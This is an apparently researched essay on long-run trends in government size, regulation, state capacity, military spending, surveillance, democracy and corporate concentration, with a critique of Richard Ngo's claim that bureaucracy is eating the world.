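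The official headcount has a different weakness because politicians have tried to hold it down. In 1950 Representative Jamie Whitten wrote a limit of 2 million permanent employees into law. Congress repealed it in the 1960s, but later presidents and Congresses kept imposing freezes and ceilings, none of which covered contractors. Part of the stability in federal employment therefore comes from moving work outside the count. GAO did not collect data on contractors, so its figures on the latest cuts can't show whether contractors took over any of the work.

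Whether contracting makes a government more capable depends on the work. Critics say that officials who contract out their most interesting tasks lose the expertise to supervise the contractors. But Dorothy Robyn, cited by Brookings, argues that private companies have provided better military housing for the money without making the armed forces less able to fight.

### State-owned companies

Governments also employ people through businesses they own. An older worldwide survey, *Statistics on Public Sector Employment*, counted more than 450 million public-sector workers, at least 200 million of them in government itself. Many of the others worked for state companies, especially in countries that had recently been communist, where the public sector still provided around 40 percent of all jobs.

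Western Europe built up much of its state sector just after the war. Britain nationalised the Bank of England in 1946, coal mining in 1947, and the railways and electricity supply in 1948. By 1979, state-owned industries produced about a tenth of Britain's output. France nationalised Renault in 1945 and the country's electricity and gas companies in 1946. In a second wave in 1982, it nationalised large banks and industrial groups.

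Margaret Thatcher's government then sold most of them. British Telecom went to private shareholders in 1984, British Gas in 1986, British Airways in 1987 and British Steel in 1988. Many other governments followed, including France's from 1986 and those of the former communist countries in the 1990s. The United States had little to sell because, as Brookings notes, it had never nationalised large industries. It has sometimes taken over single firms in an emergency, as in 2009, when the Treasury acquired about 61 percent of General Motors. It sold its last shares in 2013.

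States still own many of the world's largest companies, despite privatisation. The OECD counted 34 state-owned companies among the 500 largest by revenue in 2000 and 126 in 2023. In 2024, states controlled four of the six largest: China's State Grid, Sinopec and China National Petroleum, and Saudi Aramco. Most of the increase since 2000 comes from the growth of China's economy, not from states taking over private firms. China's private sector also grew enormously over the same period, so the rankings do not show that the Chinese state's share of the economy increased.

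The American and British governments have recently begun to intervene in individual companies again, with very different amounts of control. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In June 2025 it had acquired a "golden share" in US Steel, which has almost no financial value but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. In April 2025 Britain's Parliament gave ministers the power to direct operations at British Steel's Scunthorpe works, although a Chinese company still owned the business. The golden share and the Scunthorpe law would hardly show up in statistics on state ownership, but both gave politicians more control than the Intel stake did.

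### How to count regulation

Government budgets and staff numbers are poor measures of regulation, because a rule that costs the government little to write can cost other people a great deal to follow. Researchers have mostly measured American federal regulation in three ways.

The *Federal Register* is the government's daily journal. Its yearly page count covers everything published in it that year, including proposed rules, presidential documents and notices of meetings as well as final rules. The *Code of Federal Regulations* contains the general and permanent rules in force, and agencies remove text from it when they repeal a rule. RegData, a database from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, counts words and phrases in the Code that usually create an obligation or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited".

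| Thousands of pages, rounded to the nearest 5,000 | 1950 | 1970 | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Federal Register* (published that year) | 10 | 20 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| *Code of Federal Regulations* (in force) | 10 | 55 | 100 | 140 | 185 |

The *Register* grew enormously in the 1970s, when new federal agencies for the environment, workplace safety and consumer products began writing rules. It shrank in the 1980s and then grew again, passing 100,000 pages in 2024 before falling to roughly 60,000 in 2025. The Code has grown in every period shown. RegData's count of restrictions grew somewhat less than the number of pages did, from about 400,000 in 1970 to nearly 1.1 million by the late 2010s.

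A hypothetical rule shows how the three measures change when an agency abolishes a duty. Suppose the Code contains these sentences: "The operator must inspect each tank every year. The operator shall keep the results for five years. The operator may not fill a leaking tank." RegData counts three restrictions. To abolish the record-keeping duty, the agency publishes an eight-page proposal with its reasons and an estimate of the savings. After public comment, it publishes a twelve-page final rule.

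The agency has removed a duty, but the *Register* has gained 20 pages. The Code has lost one sentence, which probably leaves its page count unchanged. Of the three measures, only RegData's count clearly reflects the change, falling from three to two.

If the agency replaces "every year" with "every day", operators have to carry out 365 times as many inspections, but RegData still counts one "must". If the agency keeps the text but dismisses half of its inspectors, operators can ignore the rule more easily, but all three measures stay the same. None of the measures covers state licensing laws or local building codes.

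Short procedural rules can also cause long delays, which page counts of the Code barely reflect. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 is only a few pages long, but it requires federal agencies to write environmental reviews that can run to thousands of pages. Such a review of New York's plan to charge drivers for entering Manhattan took about three years, and the charge began only in January 2025.

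### Ngo's indicators

In a talk published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that "bureaucracy is eating the world". He used this to explain why some people fear that AI will concentrate power. His evidence was mostly graphs of American government spending, the number of government employees, Western governments' debt and pages of regulation.

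Spending by all levels of American government was 37.7 percent of GDP in 2025 and 44.7 percent even in 2020, according to the IMF, well below Ngo's guess of "50% or something". *How big is government* also puts it at nearly 40 percent. When a reader asked why a graph of federal outlays looked so different, Ngo correctly replied that the difference between federal and total spending explained part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Spending can also fall after it rises, which Ngo said never happens. According to the Private Enterprise Research Center's *Is There a Limit to Government* (2021), federal spending reached 25.1 percent of GDP in 2010 and then averaged almost 22 percent from 2015 to 2019.

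Ngo later marked the graph of government employees as incorrect. The number of people working for American governments has almost quadrupled since 1950, but most of them are state and local employees, and their share of all jobs has fallen since the 1970s. The point about debt is sounder, since Western governments owe far more relative to GDP than in the 1970s. But debt measures past borrowing, and a government can increase it by cutting taxes, without hiring anyone.

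The argument about regulation takes more work to check. Ngo pointed out that the graph shows the pages added each year, not the total, and reasoned that if the yearly number rises in a straight line, the total must rise quadratically, which means with the square of time. Suppose agencies add 1,000 pages in the first year, 1,100 in the second, 1,200 in the third and so on, and never remove any. Starting from nothing, the total after n years is

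1,000n + 50n(n − 1)

That gives 39,000 pages after 20 years and 118,000 after 40. Ngo is right in this case, because doubling the time roughly triples the number of pages, and the n² term accounts for a growing share of them.

Now suppose that agencies also delete a tenth of the existing pages each year before adding the new ones. The total is 1,000 pages after the first year, 900 + 1,100 = 2,000 after the second, 1,800 + 1,200 = 3,000 after the third, and 1,000n after n years. The additions are the same as before, but the total now grows in a straight line. If agencies instead add 1,000 pages every year, the total grows in a straight line without deletions and levels off at 10,000 pages with them.

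The many notices in the *Register* matter less. If one page in ten became part of the Code every year and nothing ever left it, the total would be a tenth as large but would still grow quadratically. The conclusion depends on additions continuing to rise and on repeals not keeping pace with the growing stock of rules.

The American record fits Ngo's description up to 1980 but not afterwards. The Code's growth accelerated at first, with about 45,000 pages added in the twenty years to 1970 and another 45,000 in the ten years to 1980. It then slowed, with about 40,000 pages added over the next twenty years and 45,000 over the twenty after that. The *Register*'s annual page count was about the same in 2020 as in 1980. Well over 2 million *Register* pages were published between those years, while the Code grew by about 85,000, so fewer than one *Register* page in twenty ended up as a net addition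 to the rules in force.

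## State control over people, and the checks on rulers

Most governments can tax, count and monitor their residents far more thoroughly than they could in 1950, though many now demand less military service. For most of the postwar period, rulers became less free to use these powers as they liked, because colonies gained independence and democracy spread. Democracy has since declined, by a small amount if measured by the number of countries that are democracies, but by a large amount if measured by the number of people living in them.

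### Taxing, counting and administering

Nobody can observe a state's capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, estimate it from 21 indicators for up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015. The indicators cover taxation (such as tax revenue as a share of GDP), administration (such as expert ratings of the civil service) and coercion (such as military spending per person and the share of territory that the central government controls). Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave out Mann's despotic power, so a state can score highly whether or not anyone can restrain its rulers.

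Their method treats every indicator as an imperfect reading of one hidden quantity. If θ is a country's capacity in a given year, then indicator k is

x_k = c_k + λ_k · θ + error

Here c_k is a constant, and λ_k is how strongly the indicator moves with capacity. A computer searches for the values of θ, c and λ that best fit all the readings. Indicators that usually agree with the rest get more weight, and a country with gaps in its data is scored on the indicators it has. Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate more than one kind of capacity, but the calculations did not converge. They think this is because the abilities support one another. Collecting taxes requires records and enforcement, for example, and tax revenue pays the clerks and soldiers who provide them.

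State capacity rose in most countries between 1975 and 2015. Uganda, Bolivia, Rwanda, Lesotho and Nicaragua gained the most. The largest falls were in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq, most of which had been through a war.

One check compared the index with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see how many would come back and how quickly. About 60 percent came back, after an average of 228 days. Among countries with the same income per person, a country one point higher on the index, which runs from about −2.3 to 3, returned roughly 21 percentage points more of its letters and took 69 fewer days. So the index captures something about everyday administration. But several of its indicators are expert opinions, and the series ends in 2015, before most of the recent progress in AI.

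The number of police officers per person is almost uncorrelated with a country's score (0.03), and the number of soldiers is only weakly correlated with it (0.26). Weak or threatened governments often hire more of both. The quality of a country's official statistics correlates far more strongly with its score (0.83).

*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al.) separately measures what states know about their residents. Its index covers 70 countries and records whether each has a statistics office, a civil register and a population register, and whether it can produce a census. Another test uses the ages people give to census takers. Where no school, pension office or identity card requires an exact age, many people round theirs to a number ending in 0 or 5, so the census shows far too many 40-year-olds and too few 41-year-olds. This rounding is less common in countries with high state capacity.

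States keep far more records on people than they did in 1950. Denmark produced its 1981 census entirely from registers, without sending anyone a form. Since 2010, India has issued more than a billion people identity numbers linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Tax offices in more than 100 jurisdictions now automatically exchange information about bank accounts held by one another's residents. The growth of transfers required much of this record-keeping, since a government can't pay a pension without knowing the recipient's identity, age and payment details, but the same records can also help police find dissidents.

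### Armies and military budgets

Military spending fell from 6 percent of world GDP in 1960 to 2.2 percent in 2017, according to the website HumanProgress. The end of the Cold War explains part of the fall. The IMF (2021) adds that rich countries came under pressure to control their debts after the financial crisis, while poorer ones chose to spend more on schools, health and infrastructure.

Military spending has recently risen again as a share of world GDP. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest it has recorded and 41 percent more in real terms than in 2016. That was 2.5 percent of world GDP, the highest share since 2009 according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026).

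| | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | % of GDP, 2016 | % of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| China | 336 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Russia | 190 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Germany | 114 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| India | 92 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Ukraine | 84 | 3.7 | 40 |
| Japan | 62 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| World | 2,887 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The five biggest military spenders account for 58 percent of the world total, and the United States alone for a third. China's military spending rose by 62 percent in real terms over the decade without taking a larger share of its economy. US spending fell from 3.2 times China's in 2024 to 2.8 times in 2025, mainly because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending and Washington approved no new financial aid for Ukraine in 2025. The figures for China, Russia and Ukraine are estimates.

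Armies have also shrunk relative to the population since the Second World War (Our World in Data, *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel*). Large armies were a fairly brief episode. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In war years, they mobilised on average just under 2 percent of their people in the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 3.4 percent in the twentieth. Britain reached about 10 percent at the peak of each world war.

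Onorato and colleagues think that railways made mass armies possible. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but without trains an army of millions could not have carried or found enough food. In their data, wartime armies were about 2 million men larger on average after 1859, when trains first played a major part in a war. After 1970, mobilisation fell to roughly its level before 1859. They attribute the fall to missiles and other precise long-range weapons, which make it less useful and more dangerous to gather a huge force in one place. The evidence for railways is stronger than the evidence for missiles, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and much else had changed by then.

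Nuclear weapons had already weakened the link between manpower and strength, since one bomber crew could now destroy a city. In April 1957 the British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament that nothing could effectively protect the country from hydrogen bombs, and that it could not go on devoting so much manpower to defence. He wanted to concentrate on preventing war by threatening nuclear retaliation (Hansard, 1957). The government planned to cut the armed forces from about 700,000 to 375,000 and to end conscription in 1962. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain's New Defense Policy* noted at the time that the plan would reduce manpower more than spending, because the new weapons were so expensive.

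But although nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, states still need soldiers to hold ground and police towns. Sandys still intended most of Britain's military effort to go into conventional forces, and France and the Soviet Union kept conscripting men for decades after they acquired nuclear weapons.

Conscription is one of the heaviest demands a state can make, and many states demand less of it than they did in 1950. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Much of Europe followed after the Cold War, though Swissinfo reports that some governments are now bringing conscription back or considering it. Denmark has lengthened its military service from four months to eleven, and *Military service in Europe* (Rabechault, 2025) notes that service has also been compulsory for women there since July 2025. Germany ended compulsory service in 2011 but, according to *Conscription in Europe*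 (Noll, 2025), plans a new scheme, voluntary at first, that starts with a questionnaire for 18-year-olds. Modern registers would let a government that has given up conscription find its young people again quickly, so the decline of the draft reflects choice more than lost capacity.

### Surveillance

Close surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people. That was one full-time employee for every 180 residents, or roughly one person for every 60 counting informants. Staff opened letters by hand, listened to recordings and typed reports. The Stasi still could not prevent the protests that helped bring down the regime that autumn.

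Language models could make it much cheaper for a state to read its population's messages. If each of 16 million people wrote 2,000 words a day in messages that the state could intercept, there would be 32 billion words to read each day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 267,000 people, close to the number of Stasi staff and informants combined. Paying them $30,000 a year each would cost $8 billion a year. If a language model could process a million words for $1, the same job would cost $32,000 a day, or about $12 million a year.

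Reading is only the first step, however. Suppose that 1,600 of the 16 million are organising protests, and that the model flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. The police then have a list of about 161,000 people, fewer than 1 in 100 of whom are organisers. A government that wants to arrest the right people needs a great many detectives to check the list, but one willing to punish innocent people can skip this step and, for example, stop everyone on the list from buying train tickets.

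Something like this happened on a small scale in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou in June 2022. Depositors who had lost access to their savings planned to travel there to protest, and just a handful of officials turned the Covid health codes on more than 1,300 people's phones red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. But after a national outcry, the authorities punished those responsible.

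Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that AI surveillance could give authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people. The best evidence on whether such surveillance works comes from Chinese purchases of facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found that local police bought more facial recognition, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

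It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at the effect of weather, which officials can't control. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in a downpour, but in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, fine weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology helps to suppress protest, though the places that bought it may have differed in other ways, such as having better police.

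Newer evidence is more about the spread of these tools than their effects. In a follow-up study of international trade, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years when they faced unrest. In 2025 United Nations investigators reported that Iran was using drones, cameras and a phone app to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. The same year OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool to track social media posts about protests and report them to the Chinese authorities.

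Protest is still possible under surveillance, even in China. In November 2022, people in several large cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. Police used phone location data to trace some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. AI has probably done more to help governments identify protesters than to help them deal with a crowd that has already formed.

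### More states and stronger regions

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 99 in 1960, and has had 193 since 2011. Most of the new members were former colonies, and others came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. By the UN's count, 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories in 1945. Fewer than 2 million do today. Decolonisation was one of the largest dispersals of control in history, because a few European governments lost the power to rule people who had no say in choosing them. But many of those people came under the control of a local strongman or a single party, and still could not vote their rulers out.

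Many countries have also moved power from central government to their regions. Italy set up regional governments across the country in 1970, Spain created its autonomous communities after its 1978 constitution, Belgium became a federation in 1993, and Scotland and Wales got elected assemblies in 1999. *The Rise of Regional Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, 2010) scored 42 countries on what their regions could decide and tax between 1950 and 2006. Regions gained authority in most of these countries and lost it in very few.

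Central governments can take authority back from regions, and the least democratic ones do so most easily. Russia abolished direct elections for regional governors in 2004 and brought them back in 2012 with controls on who could stand. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. Democracies do it too, as India did in 2019 when it ended the special autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and split the state into two territories under closer central control.

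### Democracy by country and by population

The largest dataset on democracy comes from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. V-Dem sorts governments into four types. A closed autocracy holds no real multiparty elections for the people who govern. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive. The figures below come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

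| | Countries, 1975 | Countries, 2025 | Share of people, 1975 | Share of people, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 20 | 31 | 17% | 7% |
| Electoral democracies | 16 | 56 | 4% | 19% |
| Electoral autocracies | 40 | 57 | 31% | 46% |
| Closed autocracies | 82 | 35 | 48% | 28% |

The number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016 and then fell to 87. That is still almost half of all countries, up from less than a quarter in 1975. The share of the world's people living in democracies has recently fallen far more steeply, from half in 2005 to 26 percent in 2025, not much above the 21 percent of 1975. According to Our World in Data, the number of people living in democracies has fallen from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion since 2016.

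India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall, because V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy. India also lowers the figure for 1975, when Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and jailed opponents. If India counted as a democracy in both years, the share of people living in democracies would have risen from about 36 to 44 percent. India's current classification is open to dispute. Journalists and opposition politicians there work under heavy pressure, but the ruling party lost its majority in the 2024 election and had to govern with allies.

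V-Dem acknowledges that many countries lie close to the line between democracy and autocracy. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95. Their Liberal Democracy Index avoids this problem by scoring countries from 0 to 1, with no dividing line. The average country's score has fallen by 10 percent since 2012, to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, to its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted average because, they argue, progress in a very small country does not make up for a decline in a huge one. Both averages matter for the concentration of power, since the unweighted one better reflects how many governments face real checks and the weighted one better reflects how many people those checks protect.

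A more basic objection is that the experts' standards may have shifted. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. But these measures can miss a government that keeps holding elections while it takes over the courts and the press, so the result casts more doubt on the size of the decline than on whether it happened. In comments summarised by Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, also observes that the decline has been slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

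### Limits on executives

V-Dem also rates how far legislatures can question and restrain the executive. Between 2015 and 2025, these checks weakened substantially in 21 countries and grew stronger in four, while the rule of law weakened in 22 and improved in seven. In the decade to 2000, many more countries had improved than declined on each measure. Media censorship is the most common tactic of governments that are becoming more autocratic. V-Dem now counts 44 such governments, and 32 of them have used it.

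The United States had one of the sharpest recent declines. Nord and colleagues report that its score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to the lowest level in over 100 years, as President Trump concentrated power in the presidency. For the first time in more than 50 years, they do not count the country as a liberal democracy. Moving its 343 million people into a lower category explains much of the fall in the share of people who live in liberal democracies. Ratings of a single year under a divisive president deserve some caution, but the experts did not lower every score, and those for elections stayed stable. The president became freer to act in the same year that the federal workforce shrank.

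## The largest firms' share of the economy

In rich market economies, the largest 1 percent of companies have a much bigger share of sales, profits and assets than they had in the 1950s, but about the same share of jobs. In the United States, that 1 percent contains tens of thousands of firms. The shares held by the largest few hundred have grown much less, except for their share of stock market value.

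### From tax tables to top shares

Kwon and colleagues estimated the largest companies' shares from a century of American tax tables, which group companies into size bands. The tables sort companies by net income from 1918 to 1974, by assets from 1931 and by sales from 1959, so no single series covers the whole period.

A hypothetical economy shows how they fit a curve through the bins. Suppose it has 100,000 corporations with total assets of $100 billion, and adding up the bins from the top gives these figures:

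| Assets above | Firms | Combined assets | Average assets | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 500 | $45 billion | $90 million | 4.5 |
| $5 million | 2,000 | $59 billion | $29.5 million | 5.9 |

Here b is the average size of firms above a size threshold, divided by that threshold. If firm sizes followed a perfect Pareto distribution, b would be the same at every threshold. In real data it varies, so Kwon and colleagues fit a smooth curve to its values.

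The top 1 percent is 1,000 firms. When the limit rises fourfold, from $5 million to $20 million, the number of firms above it falls to a quarter, so about 1,000 firms should have more than $10 million. At $10 million, b is about 5.2, halfway between the two known values. These firms average 5.2 × $10 million = $52 million and together hold $52 billion, or 52 percent of the total. Counting the top 500 firms in full and adding a third of the next bin gives just under 50 percent, because this method treats all the firms in that bin as equally large. With the real tables, the two methods give almost the same result.

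### A century of American data

The top 1 percent of American corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the top 0.1 percent rose even more, from 47 to 88 percent, so the share held by the rest of the top 1 percent fell from 23 to 9 percent. The top 1 percent's share of sales also rose, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018, as did its share of net income, from 60 percent in 1918 to 79 percent in 1974.

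The increase came at different times in different industries.

| Top 1 percent's share of assets, average for the decade | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Finance | 66% | 82% | 96% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

In manufacturing and mining, most of the increase came before the 1970s, while in services and trade most of it came afterwards. An explanation that starts with the 1980s, such as weaker enforcement of competition law, therefore leaves much of the increase unexplained. In an earlier draft, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) linked the timing to investment in research and information technology, which would fit with economies of scale.

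Several checks support the trend. Counting partnerships and sole traders along with corporations makes little difference to the top 1 percent's share of sales, and including American companies' foreign assets makes little difference to the asset series. Older manufacturing records from outside the tax tables show the 100 largest firms' share of assets rising from about 20 percent in 1909 to more than 50 percent by the 1970s. Across industries in 2012, the top 20 firms' shares in the tax data had a correlation of 0.86 with their shares in census figures.

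The 97 percent figure is inflated because assets include financial holdings. If a bank lends a manufacturer $1 million to buy a machine, the bank records a loan worth $1 million and the manufacturer records a machine worth $1 million. Total corporate assets have risen by $2 million, although the economy has gained only one machine. Banks and insurers hold a large share of total assets because they hold so many of these claims, and finance is one of the most concentrated industries. Financial holdings explain less of the rise in the top 1 percent's share of assets, because that share also grew in every non-financial sector and the top 1 percent's share of sales grew by 20 points.

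Profitability has no comparable long-run trend. Net income as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and has risen slightly since. The top 1 percent of corporations earn more per dollar of sales than the rest, but Kwon and colleagues found no noticeable change in that gap. Large firms have taken a growing share of business without a matching rise in profit margins, which is one reason not to treat that share as a measure of market power.

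### Thousands of firms or a few giants

The arrival of many tiny firms does not explain the rise in these percentile shares. Kwon and colleagues also tracked a fixed number of firms, and the sales share of the 5,000 largest American businesses followed much the same path as that of the top 0.1 percent.

The largest 0.1 percent of corporations are thousands of firms with separate boards and owners, and their number grew from about 460 in 1930 to about 5,800 in 2010. Although the group's share of all corporate assets has risen a great deal, the average share per firm has fallen from about 0.1 percent in 1930 to about 0.015 percent in recent years.

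Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that studies of a handful of giants, such as the largest 20 firms, tend to find weaker trends. White (2001), in *What's Been Happening to Aggregate Concentration in the United States?*, looked at somewhat larger groups. Among manufacturers, the largest companies' share of value added rose quickly from 1947 to 1954 and slowly for the next three decades. It fell in the 1990s, returning to its 1963 level by 1997. Outside finance, the share of assets held by the largest companies declined modestly between the late 1950s and late 1970s, and faster in the 1980s.

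White also obtained special tabulations from the Census Bureau covering nearly all private employers. In 1998 the 100 largest companies had an average of about 117,000 American employees each, and together they had 11 percent of the jobs in the data. The 1,000 largest had 27 percent. Despite a huge wave of mergers, both groups' shares had only returned to about their 1988 levels. Small firms' share fell over the same decade, so the gains went to large companies outside the top 1,000.

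White and Yang (2020), in *What Has Been Happening to Aggregate Concentration in the U.S. Economy*, found that the largest companies' share of jobs, pay and profits had been rising moderately since the mid-1990s but had not exceeded its early 1980s levels. Sales have also become more concentrated. The 50 largest companies on Fortune's list of the 500 largest American firms took 41 percent of the list's revenue in 1995 and 47.7 percent in 2018 (Fortune 2019).

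Individual large companies have had much less secure positions than large companies as a group. Conversable Economist's *The Growth of Big Business* (2026) compares lists of the ten largest American companies by sales. Five of the ten from 1955 were still on the list in 1990. Of the ten from 1990, only Exxon and Mobil remained in 2025, by then as a single company. Ma and colleagues also cite research on the United States, Germany and Britain showing that the top companies changed substantially over time.

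### Other rich countries

The same pattern appears outside the United States. Ma and colleagues added ten market economies to the American data but could not find every measure for every country.

| Measure | Countries | Top 1 percent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Switzerland, United States | About 50% in the 1950s, about 80% in the 2010s |
| Net income | Australia, Canada, Singapore, United States | About 50% in the 1940s, about 80% by 2000 |
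| Equity capital (the owners' stake in the firm) | Denmark, Germany, Switzerland | About 40% in the early 1900s, over 70% in recent decades |
| Employment | France, Germany, Switzerland, United States | About 50% throughout |

The other two countries are Britain and South Korea, where the long series cover only manufacturing. In Britain, the 100 largest manufacturers raised their share of net output from 16 percent in 1909 to 40 percent in 1970, and the share then stayed level for two decades. In South Korea, which industrialised later, the 100 largest raised their share of manufacturing sales from about 20 percent in the early 1970s to about 45 percent by the early 2010s.

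"From 50 to 80 percent" is a generous summary of the sales figures. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, charts four countries separately:

| Top 1 percent's share (approximate) | Sales, early | Sales, latest | Jobs, early | Jobs, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% (1960s) | 80% (2020) | 55% (1979) | 60% (2020) |
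| France | 60% (1950s) | 75% (2000) | 65% (1970) | 55% (2020) |
| Germany | 50% (1930s) | 73% (2020) | 50% (1930) | 48% (1980) |
| Switzerland | 50% (1960s) | 87% (2020) | 40% (1930s) | 47% (2020) |

Only the American and Swiss shares reached 80 percent, and the American and French shares started nearer 60 than 50. The Swiss figures also include all of Swiss companies' sales abroad, while the German, Austrian and Danish figures include exports but not other foreign sales. Total sales in the Swiss data rose from about 2.5 times GDP in 1995 to 5.5 times in 2020, probably because Swiss multinationals expanded overseas. Part of the rise in the Swiss share therefore has little to do with concentration inside Switzerland. The German, Austrian and Danish figures are biased downward, because large firms are more likely to have foreign operations that the data leave out.

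None of this weakens the general finding much. The top share rose on all three financial measures, under different tax systems and competition laws, and in several countries well before the recent growth of world trade. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms* (2026) similarly finds that very large firms carry more weight in more developed economies. But all the countries with long records are market economies that are rich today, so the data provide no direct evidence about China or India.

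### More sales, but not more of the jobs

The largest firms' share of jobs hardly moved. In the usual economic model, it should rise along with their shares of sales and capital, because a company that doubles its output needs roughly twice as many machines and workers. Ma and colleagues think automation is the most likely reason the share of jobs did not keep pace.

In one model, a firm can pay a fixed cost to automate work that people did before. Suppose that automating one step in a factory costs $1 million a year, whatever the factory's output, and saves $2 in wages on each unit. A firm that makes a million units saves $2 million in wages, for a net gain of $1 million. A firm that makes 100,000 units would save only $200,000, so it keeps its workers. As machines become cheaper or better, large firms automate more than small ones. The large firms' costs fall and they win more customers,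 but they don't need to hire in proportion.

This can reproduce the long-run figures. For example, the largest firms might together employ 50 workers and all other firms another 50, with each worker making one unit. If the largest firms then automate until each of their workers makes four units, they sell 200 of the 250 units, or 80 percent, but still employ half the workforce. The real figures are harder to compare because the top 1 percent of firms by sales are not all the same firms as the top 1 percent by employees. An oil trader, for example, can rank near the top by sales without being in the top 1 percent by employees.

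The exception is retail and wholesale trade, where the largest firms' share of jobs has risen almost as much as their share of sales. A supermarket chain can automate its accounts and parts of its warehouses, but so far it has needed people in every shop, so it hires more staff when it opens more shops. Cheaper equipment still helps the big chains most, but they grow by adding both equipment and people.

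The model predicts that capital per worker should have grown faster in manufacturing than in trade, and American data since the 1940s show that it did. That supports the explanation, though a comparison of two sectors can't rule out every other cause. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the study also considered two alternatives, neither of which fully explained the evidence. Large firms might have raised their prices, which increases sales without adding jobs, or moved jobs to contractors, as when a carmaker replaces its own cleaners with an outside firm.

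If automation is the main cause, it was already letting large manufacturers expand their share of business without a larger share of the workforce decades before modern AI. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could let a few people do the work of a huge staff, which would be a much more extreme version of this. The largest firms still employ about half of all workers, so as a group they still need a large workforce despite automation.

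### Comparing companies with states

Popular rankings often make companies look larger than countries by comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP. Revenue includes money the company pays its suppliers. GDP counts only value added, which is the value of a producer's output minus what it bought from others to make it. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $30, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $60, and the baker sells the bread for $100, their revenues add up to $190, but their value added is 30 + 30 + 40 = $100, the price of the bread.

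Fortune describes the $13.7 trillion revenue of America's 500 largest companies in 2018 as equivalent to more than two thirds of the US economy. Their share of American output was smaller, because some of that revenue paid for goods and services from other firms. For example, EconoSpeak's *Comparing Companies to Nations* (2017) gives Walmart's 2016 revenue as $485.9 billion, its operating income as $22.8 billion and its operating expenses as just over $100 billion. Roughly three quarters of Walmart's revenue paid for the goods it sold. The remaining quarter, made up of operating income and operating expenses, still overstates its value added, because operating expenses include purchases from other firms, such as electricity.

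Fewer companies rank among the world's largest economies when they are measured by value added. A well-known claim holds that 51 of the 100 largest economies are corporations. *Factoid watch* (Quiggin 2003) reports that when two Belgian researchers used value added, only 37 companies remained in the top 100 and two in the top 50, with Walmart in 44th place and Exxon in 48th. Their paper, *Are multinationals really bigger than nations?* (de Grauwe and Camerman 2003), also found no evidence that multinationals had grown relative to countries over the previous two decades.

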